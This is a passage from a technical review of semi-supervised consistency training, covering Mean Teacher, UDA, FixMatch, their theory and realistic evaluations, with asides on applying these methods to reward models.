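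Accuracy can also stay high while the reward itself is damaged. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on human comparisons with some labels swapped. With 10% swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts such shrinkage. If judges would always prefer A but 10% of the labels are reversed, the best-fitting probability is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. With 30% reversed, the gap is 0.85. A still gets the higher reward in both cases, but an agent's training also depends on the size of the reward. Laine and Aila's test measured only whether the top class was correct, so it would not detect this kind of shrinkage.

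### Averaging the weights instead

Temporal ensembling has to store a prediction for every training example. This takes half a million numbers for CIFAR-10 and over a billion for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The ImageNet predictions can stay on disk because training uses each one rarely.

The delay is a more serious limitation. Each target changes only once per epoch, so the larger the dataset, the longer the network trains on outdated targets. Tarvainen and Valpola considered refreshing all the targets more often, but to keep the interval fixed as the dataset grows, the number of evaluations per epoch would have to grow with the square of the dataset's size. An example that appears only once never gets a target. This would be a problem in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps producing new behaviour.

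Their alternative, Mean Teacher, averages the network's weights. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher that supplies the targets. After every training step t, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′_t = αθ′_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ_t

The consistency loss compares their predictions for the same input:

J(θ) = average over x, η and η′ of ‖f(x, θ′, η′) − f(x, θ, η)‖²

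Here η and η′ are the random noise, dropout and augmentation in the two passes. Training treats the teacher's prediction as fixed and adjusts only the student, whereas in the Π-model gradients flow through both passes.

With α = 0.999, a teacher weight of 0.2 moves to 0.2001 when the student's corresponding weight is 0.3. The average covers about the last 1,000 steps, which is two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. Temporal ensembling with α = 0.6 covers a similar span, about two and a half epochs. Unlike in temporal ensembling, whatever the student learns from one batch affects the teacher's predictions for every image at the next step.

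On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola first set α to 0.99, because the student improves quickly early in training and the teacher should discard its old weights. They later raised it to 0.999. Good values spanned roughly a factor of ten, and results got worse quickly outside that range. The method still needed perturbations, and it performed poorly with neither dropout nor augmentation.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the predictions. The two give similar results when the weights being averaged are close, as they are at neighbouring steps of one training run. The averaged network is more accurate than the latest student, particularly early in training, when large update steps make the student's weights noisy. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) consider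 this accuracy a key reason why averaged teachers work. They also tried copying the averaged weights back into the student, but noisy updates soon undid the improvement.

### How much Mean Teacher adds

On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher had an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for Tarvainen and Valpola's version of the Π-model and 27.77% for training on the labels alone. Mean Teacher's error was slightly lower than the 4.42% that temporal ensembling reached with 1,000 labels. With 500 labels, Mean Teacher's error was 4.18%, almost a percentage point lower than temporal ensembling's.

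The comparison with their Π-model is a fair test of the teacher, because they evaluated both models with averaged weights. The comparison with temporal ensembling relies on Laine and Aila's published figures, but the two teams' Π-models had similar errors on SVHN (6.83% and 6.65% with 500 labels), so differences in set-up probably explain little of the gain.

Mean Teacher did not have this advantage on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labels and a similar network, its error was 12.31%, compared with 12.16% for temporal ensembling. Oliver and colleagues left temporal ensembling out of their tests, saying that Mean Teacher had outperformed it, which is true of SVHN but not of this CIFAR-10 result.

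Tarvainen and Valpola's best-known figures come from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Mean Teacher's error fell from 12.31% to 6.28% solely because a 26-layer residual network replaced the smaller one. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, Mean Teacher with a 152-layer network reached a top-five error of 9.11%, where the previous best was 35.24%. That improvement combines a new method with a much stronger network, and there is no matching result for that network without a teacher.

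More unlabelled data narrowed the gap between Mean Teacher and the Π-model. With 500 SVHN labels and no extra images, Mean Teacher had an error of 4.18% and the Π-model had 6.83%. With 500,000 extra images, the errors fell to 2.46% and 3.26%. With every label and no extra images, both methods had an error of 2.50%.

### Predictions or weights

*There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* compares averaging weights with averaging predictions, though for making final predictions rather than training targets. The researchers took pairs of networks from late in the same training run, for both the Π-model and Mean Teacher. Averaging a pair's weights reduced error by 1.2 points from the pair's mean, and averaging their predictions reduced it by 0.9. The difference is small given the uncertainty of 0.2 in each figure.

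Both gains were larger than in supervised training, apparently because consistency training keeps changing the network's predictions even late in training. Π-models saved ten epochs apart disagreed on 7.1% of test images, compared with 3.9% for supervised networks. Averaging the weights from many points late in training gave a Π-model with a large network an error of 5.0% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and it overtook a Mean Teacher model averaged in the same way. Averaging weights late in training can therefore provide some of the benefit of an averaged teacher.

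Averaging predictions can also be combined with averaging weights. When Liu and colleagues computed their running average of predictions from a weight-averaged network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise rose from 72.54% to 76.50%.

Weight averaging has also helped with real human labelling errors, again in image classification. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, in which annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images. Their averaged network reached 65.15% accuracy, against 55.50% for the best network without averaging. But its accuracy peaked halfway through training and then fell back to 55.5% as the learning rate dropped and the network memorised the wrong labels, so the gain depended on stopping at the right time.

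For a small, fixed dataset that training goes through many times, temporal ensembling takes less computation, since Mean Teacher has to run the teacher as well as the student at every step. Mean Teacher suits large datasets and streams of new examples. It can work badly with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's activations using statistics gathered during training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that networks averaged over long windows could fail completely unless these statistics were recomputed, which is too slow to do throughout training. This problem does not affect transformers, the networks behind language models, because they do not use batch normalisation.

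For a large reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, storing past predictions takes far less memory than keeping an averaged copy of the model. An averaged copy of an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas one stored probability for each of a million pairs takes up about four megabytes. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses stored predictions, averaging each pair's pseudo-labels across training iterations.

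## Stronger augmentation of unlabelled data

Most of the perturbations discussed so far are mild, such as dropout, a shift of a few pixels, or an adversarial change of limited size. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the consistency penalty but altered the inputs much more. Their method, unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), uses image distortions and paraphrases that were already known to make classifiers more accurate in supervised learning.

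### The objective

UDA adds a consistency term to the ordinary supervised loss:

L(θ) = average of −log p_θ(y | x) over labelled examples + λ × average of H(p_θ̃(u), p_θ(û)) over unlabelled examples

Here û is an altered copy of the unlabelled input u, p_θ is the prediction of a network with parameters θ, and H is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments.

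The symbol θ̃ stands for a fixed copy of the current parameters, as in virtual adversarial training. Without it, the network could also lower the penalty by making its prediction for the original more like its usually worse prediction for the distorted version. The fixed copy has exactly the network's current weights, unlike the averaged teacher in Mean Teacher.

### Alterations for images and text

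Xie and colleagues argue that the quality of the alterations is crucial. Alterations should be valid, meaning that they leave the correct label unchanged, and diverse, so that the penalty links each example to many that look different. They should also suit the task, because a change that is harmless in one task can matter in another. Xie and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions, that better alterations reduce the number of labels needed.

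For images, UDA used a version of the method from *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019). RandAugment picks N operations at random from a list of 14, such as rotating, shearing and changing the contrast, and applies each at strength M. An earlier method, AutoAugment, needed labelled data to search for good combinations of operations, which is a problem when labels are scarce. UDA's version picks two operations from a slightly different list of 15 and applies each with a probability of one half, at a random strength. Error on CIFAR-10 fell gradually as the researchers allowed more kinds of operation.

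Cubuk and colleagues found that the best distortion strength increases with the size of the training set. They suggest that strong distortion adds too much noise when there are few examples. If so, it should suit the plentiful unlabelled images better than the few labelled ones.

For text, UDA mainly uses back-translation, in which a translation model turns each English sentence into French and a second model turns it back. The models sample words according to their probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often unlikely words appear. At a temperature of 0 the paraphrases were valid but identical, and at 1 they were diverse but barely readable. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best.

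Other ways of paraphrasing involve a similar trade-off. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, found that back-translating Reddit comments with DeepL preserved their meaning better than paraphrasing them with GPT-3.5 (a similarity of 0.87 against about 0.70), but changed fewer of the words. Back-translation also depends on a good translation model, which many languages lack, including Hausa and Fongbe (*When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, 2026).

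Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, and a single keyword can determine the topic of a text. For topic classification, Xie and colleagues therefore replaced words according to their TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection. Words with lower scores were more likely to be replaced, mostly by other uninformative words, and the highest-scoring word was always kept. At the setting they used, this could change more than half of a text.

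### Masking, sharpening and filtering

UDA also includes techniques unrelated to augmentation. Confidence masking leaves an unlabelled example out of the consistency loss unless the network gives some class a probability above a threshold, which was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.5 on ImageNet. Sharpening then makes the target more confident by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

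Suppose the network predicts (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for an image. The highest probability exceeds 0.8, so the image is included in the consistency loss. UDA used a temperature of τ = 0.4, so each probability is raised to the power 1/τ = 2.5. This gives 0.666, 0.0032 and 0.0006, or about (0.994, 0.005, 0.001) after rescaling. Even if the network makes the same prediction for the altered copy, this target pushes the first probability towards 0.994, much as self-training would.

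Unlabelled data from another source may contain few examples of the right classes. To filter it, the researchers train a classifier on the original data, run it on the new data, and keep the examples it assigns to each class most confidently. Filtering may not always matter, since Laine and Aila saw no benefit on CIFAR-100 from choosing outside images from matching classes.

Another technique slows down learning from the labelled examples, which a network can memorise long before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. It leaves an example out of the supervised loss while the network gives the correct label a probability above a ceiling, which rises to 1 during training. Xie and colleagues tested this on Yelp-5, a set of reviews with one to five stars, using 2,500 labelled and six million unlabelled reviews. The error was 41.35% with the best schedule for raising the ceiling and 50.81%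 without the technique. Training on the labelled reviews alone gave 50.80%, so on this task even good paraphrases did not help until the technique prevented early overfitting.

### What the stronger alterations added

To test whether alterations that help supervised learning also help consistency training, Xie and colleagues used several of them in both settings.

| Task and alteration | Error with all labels | Error with few labels and unlabelled data |
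|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crop and flip | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| CIFAR-10, Cutout | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| CIFAR-10, RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |
| Yelp-5, none | 38.36% | 50.80% |
| Yelp-5, random word replacement | 37.24% | 43.38% |
| Yelp-5, back-translation | 36.71% | 41.35% |

"Few labels" means 4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 2,500 on Yelp-5. For the Yelp-5 row without an alteration, the model is trained on labelled data only. The rows rank in the same order in both columns, but the differences are much larger with few labels. On CIFAR-10, switching from crops and flips to RandAugment lowers the error by 1.1 points with all labels and by 6.6 points with few.

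But simpler alternatives provide most of the gain. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, gives about four fifths of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and replacing words with random ones gives about the same share on Yelp-5.

With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, UDA with RandAugment had an error of 5.43%, the same as Cutout with 4,000 labels, while virtual adversarial training had an error of 36.03%. With 10,000 unlabelled images instead of 50,000, UDA's error with 250 labels rose to 23.17%. Using 4,000 labels with the smaller unlabelled set reduced it only to 10.32%, so cutting the unlabelled data fivefold raised the error more than cutting the labels sixteenfold.

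On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, applying RandAugment to the labelled images raised top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, from 55.09% to 58.84%. UDA raised it further to 68.78%. This second gain, of about ten points, came from using the unlabelled images, and includes the effect of masking and sharpening. With all the labels and 1.3 million filtered images from outside ImageNet, UDA raised accuracy only from 78.43% to 79.05%.

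The best-known text result is on IMDb, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. With 20 labelled reviews, UDA reached an error of 4.20%, lower than the 4.51% of a model trained on 25,000. The starting model mattered a great deal. The best result came from a version of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, with further training on unlabelled reviews.

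| Starting point, IMDb with 20 labels | Labels only | With UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| Larger BERT, further trained on reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

The model with 25,000 labels had no further pretraining on reviews. Most of the drop from 43.27% to 4.20% came from pretraining, but UDA still removed about a third of the errors that remained in the last row. On Yelp-5, with 2,500 labels and the same kind of initialisation, it lowered the error only from 32.39% to 32.08%. Xie and colleagues point out that five-way ratings are harder to predict than two-way ones. Another possible reason is that neighbouring star ratings, like answers of similar quality, may have no clear gap between them.

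### Random words instead of paraphrases

Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, tested how much UDA's success on text depends on good paraphrases. They gave each word a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word from the vocabulary, which often made the text ungrammatical. They started from BERT, used ten labels per class, and used a plain Kullback-Leibler divergence as the consistency loss.

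On film, Yelp and Amazon reviews, random replacement did at least as well as back-translation. The fourth task was to judge from passages of medical papers whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. Random replacement improved the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) by 6 points on this task, while back-translation lowered it by 7.5. The researchers suspect back-translation did badly because the translation models had not been trained on scientific text.

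They then dropped the unlabelled data and applied the consistency loss only to the labelled examples. On the three review datasets, this still gave 20% to 48% of the improvement from using the full unlabelled set. On film reviews, the share was 22% with the standard BERT and 74% after further training on the unlabelled reviews. In the second case, BERT had already learned much of what it could from the unlabelled reviews, so using them again for consistency training added less.

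These results suggest that an alteration doesn't have to be realistic. The verdict in a review is spread over many words, so the label is usually still correct after a third of them are lost. It seems to be enough for alterations to be diverse and preserve the label, and Cutout's results on images support this. The alteration still has to suit the task. Lowell and colleagues also tested sequence tagging, where each word has its own label, for instance as part of a person's name. Replacements suggested by BERT worked better on this task than random ones, but both kinds made the model worse on one of the three datasets.

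Studies of supervised augmentation without a consistency loss also give little reason to pay for elaborate paraphrases. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, compared language-model paraphrases with a cheaper method in which BERT inserts extra words. In most cases they found no significant difference. The paraphrases had a clear advantage only with about 5 to 20 examples per label. A batch of them cost roughly $5, compared with $0.30 using BERT. Back-translation kept the label in 98% to 99% of the cases they checked, but about 80% of its output was duplicates.

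*How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) found that neither back-translation nor simple word edits reliably improved pretrained models, even with little training data. However, Lowell and colleagues got gains from similar alterations on small labelled sets, so the consistency loss may matter more than the choice of alteration.

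### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified UDA by replacing the sharpened target with an ordinary pseudo-label. Each unlabelled image u goes through these steps:

1. The network predicts class probabilities q for a weakly altered version of u, which the method has flipped or shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, the corresponding class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss.
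3. The network learns to predict the pseudo-label for a strongly altered version of u, produced with RandAugment or a similar method followed by Cutout.

In symbols, the loss on unlabelled images is

L_u = average of 1[max(q) ≥ 0.95] × H(q̂, p(A(u)))

where q̂ gives the most probable class a probability of 1, A(u) is the strongly altered image, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

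This single term combines pseudo-labelling and consistency. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.97 on both the weak and strong versions, the loss is 0.03 and pushes the probability slightly towards 1, as in self-training. If the strong version gets only 0.40, the loss is 0.92, and most of it comes from the disagreement. The prediction of 0.85 in the earlier example would pass UDA's threshold but not FixMatch's. FixMatch does not use averaging over time to produce the targets, and it uses a running average of the weights only for its final evaluation.

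Sohn and colleagues reimplemented the earlier methods in the same code and compared them on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Error with 250 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Π-model | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Pseudo-labels alone | 49.78% | 16.09% |
| Mean Teacher | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| UDA | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch with RandAugment | 5.07% | 4.26% |

UDA's error with 250 labels is higher here than the 5.43% that Xie and colleagues reported, so some of FixMatch's lead may come from the implementation. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, FixMatch's top-1 error was 28.54%, 2.7 points lower than UDA's.

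These results depend on the strength of the alterations at each step, not only on combining pseudo-labels with consistency. When the researchers used weak alterations in step 3 as well, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. When they used strong alterations in step 1, training diverged early. The method seems to need a weakly altered image to get a reliable label and a strongly altered one to learn from.

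The other choices mattered less. With a threshold, sharpened targets did about as well as hard labels. A much lower threshold let more images through but reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so having accurate pseudo-labels mattered more than having many. The threshold also removes the need to raise the consistency weight slowly. An untrained network rarely gives any class a probability of 0.95, so the unlabelled loss starts small.

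Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, suggest why the strong version is useful. A network can recognise a car by its wheels or by its headlights, but one trained with few labels may learn only the wheels. If Cutout hides the wheels in the strong version, the pseudo-label from the weak version is still "car", so the network has to learn the headlights too. The researchers proved a version of this for a small three-layer network, assuming that every class has two such features and that strong augmentation sometimes removes one.

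Accuracy still depends on which few images are labelled. With a single labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending on the images and the training run. Median accuracy was 78% when the labelled images were typical of their class, but 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers.

### Text and pretrained models

FixMatch has been less dependable on text. Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, used it with back-translation and a pretrained language model. With 20 labelled IMDb reviews, its average F1 over the two classes was 93.4, against 83.3 for training on labels alone. On SST-2, which also has two classes of film reviews but much shorter texts, it scored 37.3 with 40 labels, against 74.7 for labels alone. A model that always gives the same answer would score about 33, so FixMatch had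 nearly collapsed. Continuing the language model's pretraining on the unlabelled texts before ordinary fine-tuning gave 82.6.

Pretraining has also reduced the method's advantage on images. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that a linear classifier on the pretrained vision model DINOv2 already reaches 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with limited labels, so they used six harder datasets. When hyperparameters were carefully tuned, fine-tuning on the labelled data alone often matched or beat FixMatch and three later methods. Self-training improved on these results when the pseudo-labels came from several models fine-tuned in different ways. Language-model reward models also start from pretrained models, so FixMatch's large gains on networks trained from scratch are a poor guide to how much it would help them.

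### A template for reward learning

FixMatch was easy to adapt to preference pairs because it needs only a predicted probability, a threshold and two versions of each input. Park and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 for their simulated robots and randomly cropped the segments to produce the altered versions. For text, *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) also uses hard pseudo-labels and a confidence threshold, and *PerSPL* (2026) recomputes its pseudo-labels in each training round.

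Hard labels stretch the scale of the rewards on which the agent trains. Suppose the total rewards of two options differ by 3, so the predicted preference is 0.95. Plain consistency trains the model to predict the same gap of 3 for an altered version of the pair. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.4 multiplies the target gap by 2.5, to 7.5. A hard label sets no finite target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In image classification, this effect only makes the predictions overconfident, which is mostly not a problem.

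## Why consistency can replace labels, and when it cannot

FixMatch classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training with 250 labels, even though consistency training never gives the model the class of an unlabelled image. Two theoretical analyses explain how so few labels can be enough and what conditions the data and the alterations must meet.

### Labels spreading through a graph

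Xie and colleagues treat every possible input as a node in a graph. An edge joins two inputs if one of UDA's alterations can turn one into the other. They make three assumptions about the alterations:

- They stay in the domain, so every altered input could also occur in the unlabelled data.
- They keep the correct label.
- They are reversible: if an alteration can turn x into x̂, another can turn x̂ back into x.

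Because alterations don't change an input's label, no edge joins inputs of different classes. Each connected component of the graph therefore contains a single class, although one class may have several components. A perfectly consistent classifier makes the same prediction for any two inputs joined by an edge, and therefore for every input in a component. One labelled example then determines the class of every input in its component.

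Augmenting the labelled examples alone extends their labels only to direct neighbours. Xie and colleagues compare this with consistency training in an example with 15 inputs, where the labels alone determine the output for four. With strong alterations, augmenting the labelled examples raises this number to nine, and consistency training raises it to all 15. With weak alterations, the numbers are seven and ten, respectively.

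Suppose component i contains a share P_i of the data. A test example falls into it with probability P_i, and m labelled examples all miss it with probability (1 − P_i)^m. The probability that the labels do not determine the class of a test example is therefore

Pr = sum over components i of P_i × (1 − P_i)^m

With 20 labels and ten components of equal size, the chance that a given component gets no label is 0.9^20, or 12%. With 100 equal components, it is 0.99^20, or 82%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 29 labels for ten components and about 300 for 100, so the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. Stronger alterations reduce the number of labels needed by joining components of the same class. A small component remains a problem however well connected the rest of the data is, because a component with 1% of the data still has an 82% chance of getting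 none of the 20 labels.

The formula leaves out the network and assumes that training finds a perfectly consistent classifier. It also counts an edge however unlikely the alteration is. In practice, alterations evidently don't have to stay in the domain or be reversible, since Cutout and random word replacement each break at least one of these assumptions and still work. It matters more that they preserve the label, because a single edge between a cat and a dog merges their components, and the theorem no longer applies to either.

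### How a model can become more accurate than its pseudo-labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) allow a few such edges. They call two inputs neighbours if altered versions of them can coincide to within a small amount of noise. Their theory makes two assumptions.

Expansion means that every small group of inputs from one class has many neighbours in that class. Formally, if a set V contains no more than a fraction a of the class, its neighbourhood contains at least c times as much of the class as V does, or all of it. With c = 6, any group that makes up 2% of all cats has a neighbourhood containing at least 12% of them, so a small group cannot be isolated from the rest of its class.

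Separation means that only a small share μ of inputs have any altered version with a different correct label.

The main theorem concerns a student trained on another model's pseudo-labels. It requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong for less than a third of every class, and c to be above 3 for sets up to the size of those errors. The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency between altered versions of an input. Its error then satisfies

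student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6 and a pseudo-label error of 10%, the student's error is at most 4% + 2.4μ. As c falls to 3, the bound rises to at least the full pseudo-label error and no longer guarantees any improvement.

A student can beat the labels it learns from, without seeing any better ones, because wrong labels are hard to fit consistently. Suppose c = 6, μ = 0 and the student is perfectly consistent. If it classified everything correctly, it would disagree with the 10% of pseudo-labels that are wrong. If it instead repeats the errors on a share v of the inputs, consistency forces it to get their neighbours wrong too, and these make up at least 6v of all inputs. At most 10% of inputs have wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts correct pseudo-labels on at least 6v − 10%. It also contradicts the remaining 10% − v of wrong pseudo-labels,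 for a total of at least 5v. Once v is above 2%, this total exceeds 10%, and correct answers would fit the pseudo-labels better. The student can therefore repeat errors on at most 2% of inputs, and a similar count limits its new errors to another 2%.

Stronger alterations raise c by giving each input more neighbours, but they may also raise μ. If c rises from 4 to 6 and no labels change, the bound falls from 6.7% to 4%. The gain disappears if the stronger alterations change the labels of more than about 1.1% of inputs.

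Wei and colleagues also prove a result for training without any labels. It only requires c to be above 1, but this must hold for sets of up to half a class. If the classifier is as consistent as possible and predicts every class often enough, it recovers the true classes with an error of at most the larger of 2μ and cμ/(c − 1). Labels are then needed only to name the classes. The requirement to predict every class rules out a classifier that gives the same output for every input.

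Expansion is an assumption about all possible inputs. It does not hold within a training set, whose images are too far apart to be neighbours, so the network has to extend its consistency to unseen images in between. To test whether the assumption is realistic, the researchers used BigGAN, an image generator. They found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among the images BigGAN could produce, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. These examples make expansion plausible but do not establish that c is above 3 for real photographs.

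### When the assumptions fail

A 6 turned upside down is a 9. If the alterations include a half-turn, a consistent classifier has to give both digits the same label. The consistency penalty cannot reveal this mistake, because the penalty falls as the classifier learns to confuse the two digits. In the bound, the factor multiplying μ is always above 2, so each percentage point of inputs whose label can change may add more than two points of error.

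The counting argument also depends on wrong pseudo-labels having mostly correct neighbours. Suppose all the labelled cats are dark, and the network labels every white cat as a dog with high confidence. The neighbours of a white cat are mostly other white cats with the same wrong label, so consistency reinforces the error. A confidence threshold does not remove these labels, because they all have high confidence.

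Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, split the unlabelled images into three groups by the network's confidence, with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and gave each group its own small set of trainable weights. Images with high-confidence predictions got hard pseudo-labels, and those in the middle group got soft targets. For the rest, the loss discouraged high confidence in the network's top guess. On food photographs with two labels per class, accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 87.7% for a single set of weights of the same total size. The researchers acknowledge that the method still depends on reliable confidence scores, so it offers little protection against confident errors.

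Unlabelled data can also contain classes that aren't part of the task. If the task is to tell ten people's faces apart, most faces in a large collection belong to none of the ten, but any pseudo-label they receive will still be one of those ten people. Oliver and colleagues simulated this with the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, using 400 labelled images of each and unlabelled images from four classes. They varied how many of those four were among the six. With enough mismatch, adding the unlabelled images made the results worse, although retuning might have narrowed the gap.

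Laine and Aila had seen gains on CIFAR-100 from mostly irrelevant images, but they added those images to a full set of labelled ones, whereas in the CIFAR-10 test irrelevant images replaced relevant unlabelled ones. Pretraining does not remove the problem. When Liu, Fang and colleagues added unlabelled images of birds from outside the task to a bird-recognition dataset, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.5%. Six other methods, including their own, lost between six and seven percentage points.

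### Testing the methods under realistic conditions

Oliver and colleagues also asked whether semi-supervised learning is the best response to a shortage of labels. A common alternative is transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on another labelled dataset. They trained their standard network on ImageNet, with the images shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, and then fine-tuned it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method using the same architecture.

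ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. After the researchers removed 252 similar classes from ImageNet, the error rose to 12.91%, still about as good as the best semi-supervised result. Transfer from ImageNet to the house numbers of SVHN did not work well, so transfer depends on having a related dataset. The researchers did not test combining transfer with semi-supervised learning.

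Another problem is how experimenters choose settings such as the consistency weight. Studies on SVHN often train with 1,000 labels but compare settings on about 7,000 more labeled images held out for validation. In practice, someone who had those extra labels would train on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, it takes nearly 20,000 validation examples to be 95% sure that a measured error is within one percentage point of the true one. With 100 examples, a tenth as many as the training labels, the same bound gives a margin of about 14 points.

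That bound is conservative, and two methods may be easier to compare than it implies when they are tested on the same images. The researchers therefore drew ten random validation sets of each size and measured how much the results varied. With validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, they could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when they compared the methods' errors on the same images.

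### Starting from a large pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues found that pretraining can reduce the advantage of semi-supervised learning on images, but the effect varies with the method and the task. They fine-tuned the vision models DINOv2 and CLIP on their six datasets, each with two numbers of labels. The tasks included classifying satellite photographs, grading eye disease and counting objects. To avoid relying on a large validation set, they selected settings by combining seven statistics that need no labels.

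The paper that introduced V-PET compared FixMatch with SoftMatch and V-PET. SoftMatch gives less confident pseudo-labels a smaller weight instead of discarding them. V-PET is a version of self-training in which several fine-tuned models vote on each unlabelled example. It then trains one model on all the resulting pseudo-labels, without a confidence threshold.

In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later reran these methods on three new random splits of the same datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the twelve settings. All results use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while its original weights stay fixed.

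| Method | CLIP, Zhang and colleagues | DINOv2, Zhang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% | 55.0% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| V-PET | 60.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |

FixMatch did not beat labels-only training in any column. SoftMatch gained about four or five points in two columns and lost six in the other. V-PET was the best method in the original study and the worst in the rerun, so its advantage seems to depend on the splits or on how the researchers chose the settings.

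The averages don't show how much the results differ between tasks. In the rerun, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite photographs with one label per class from 55.7% to 73.2%. On eye scans with 40 labels per class, it lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 44.1%, and V-PET lowered it to 24.1%. One possible reason is that neighbouring grades of disease, like star ratings, have no gap between them. SoftMatch also raised accuracy at counting objects from 46.6% to 66.8% with 20 labels per class, which fits the theory less well because an alteration that hides an object changes the correct count.

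Liu, Fang and colleagues, who also used a pretrained model and LoRA, found much clearer benefits on everyday photographs. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch raised accuracy from 64.4% to 77.3% with four labels per class, but only from 84.6% to 86.4% with 100. With four labels per class, training on the labels alone gave an error of 36%, slightly above the limit for each class in the theorem of Wei and colleagues. FixMatch still helped, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

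Their results also help separate the effect of consistency from that of self-training. On the food photographs with two labels per class, training on pseudo-labels alone lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.4%. FixMatch, which adds consistency, raised it to 75.1%.

The choice of task is one likely reason for the difference between the two sets of studies. Pretrained models already represent everyday photographs well. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a linear classifier on DINOv2 reached 83.1% on the food photographs with ten labels per class, but only 41.2% on the eye scans with 80. For the photographs, pseudo-labels are more accurate, and images of the same class are more likely to be close together in the model's representation. Unlabelled data may therefore help least on tasks where the pretrained representation is weakest.

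The choice of method also matters. *μMatch* (2026) started from pretrained models to outline structures in electron-microscope images of cells. The best semi-supervised method raised the score for cell nuclei from 0.375 to 0.574, but FixMatch did worse than labels-only training in every case. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) applied pseudo-labels to OpenVLA, a pretrained model for controlling robots, when only 10% of the recorded trajectories included the correct actions. Its success rate on a set of long tasks was 82.3%, compared with 70.3% for supervised fine-tuning. The two models also used different forms of LoRA, which may account for part of the gain.

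Lin and colleagues picked the settings in their rerun by test accuracy, so their scores are what a user could get by knowing in advance which settings work best. When they instead used the label-free statistics to choose among all the human-designed methods and settings, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points, and by 43 in the worst case. SoftMatch's average advantage over labels-only training was only five points, so a poor choice can lose more accuracy than the unlabelled data adds.

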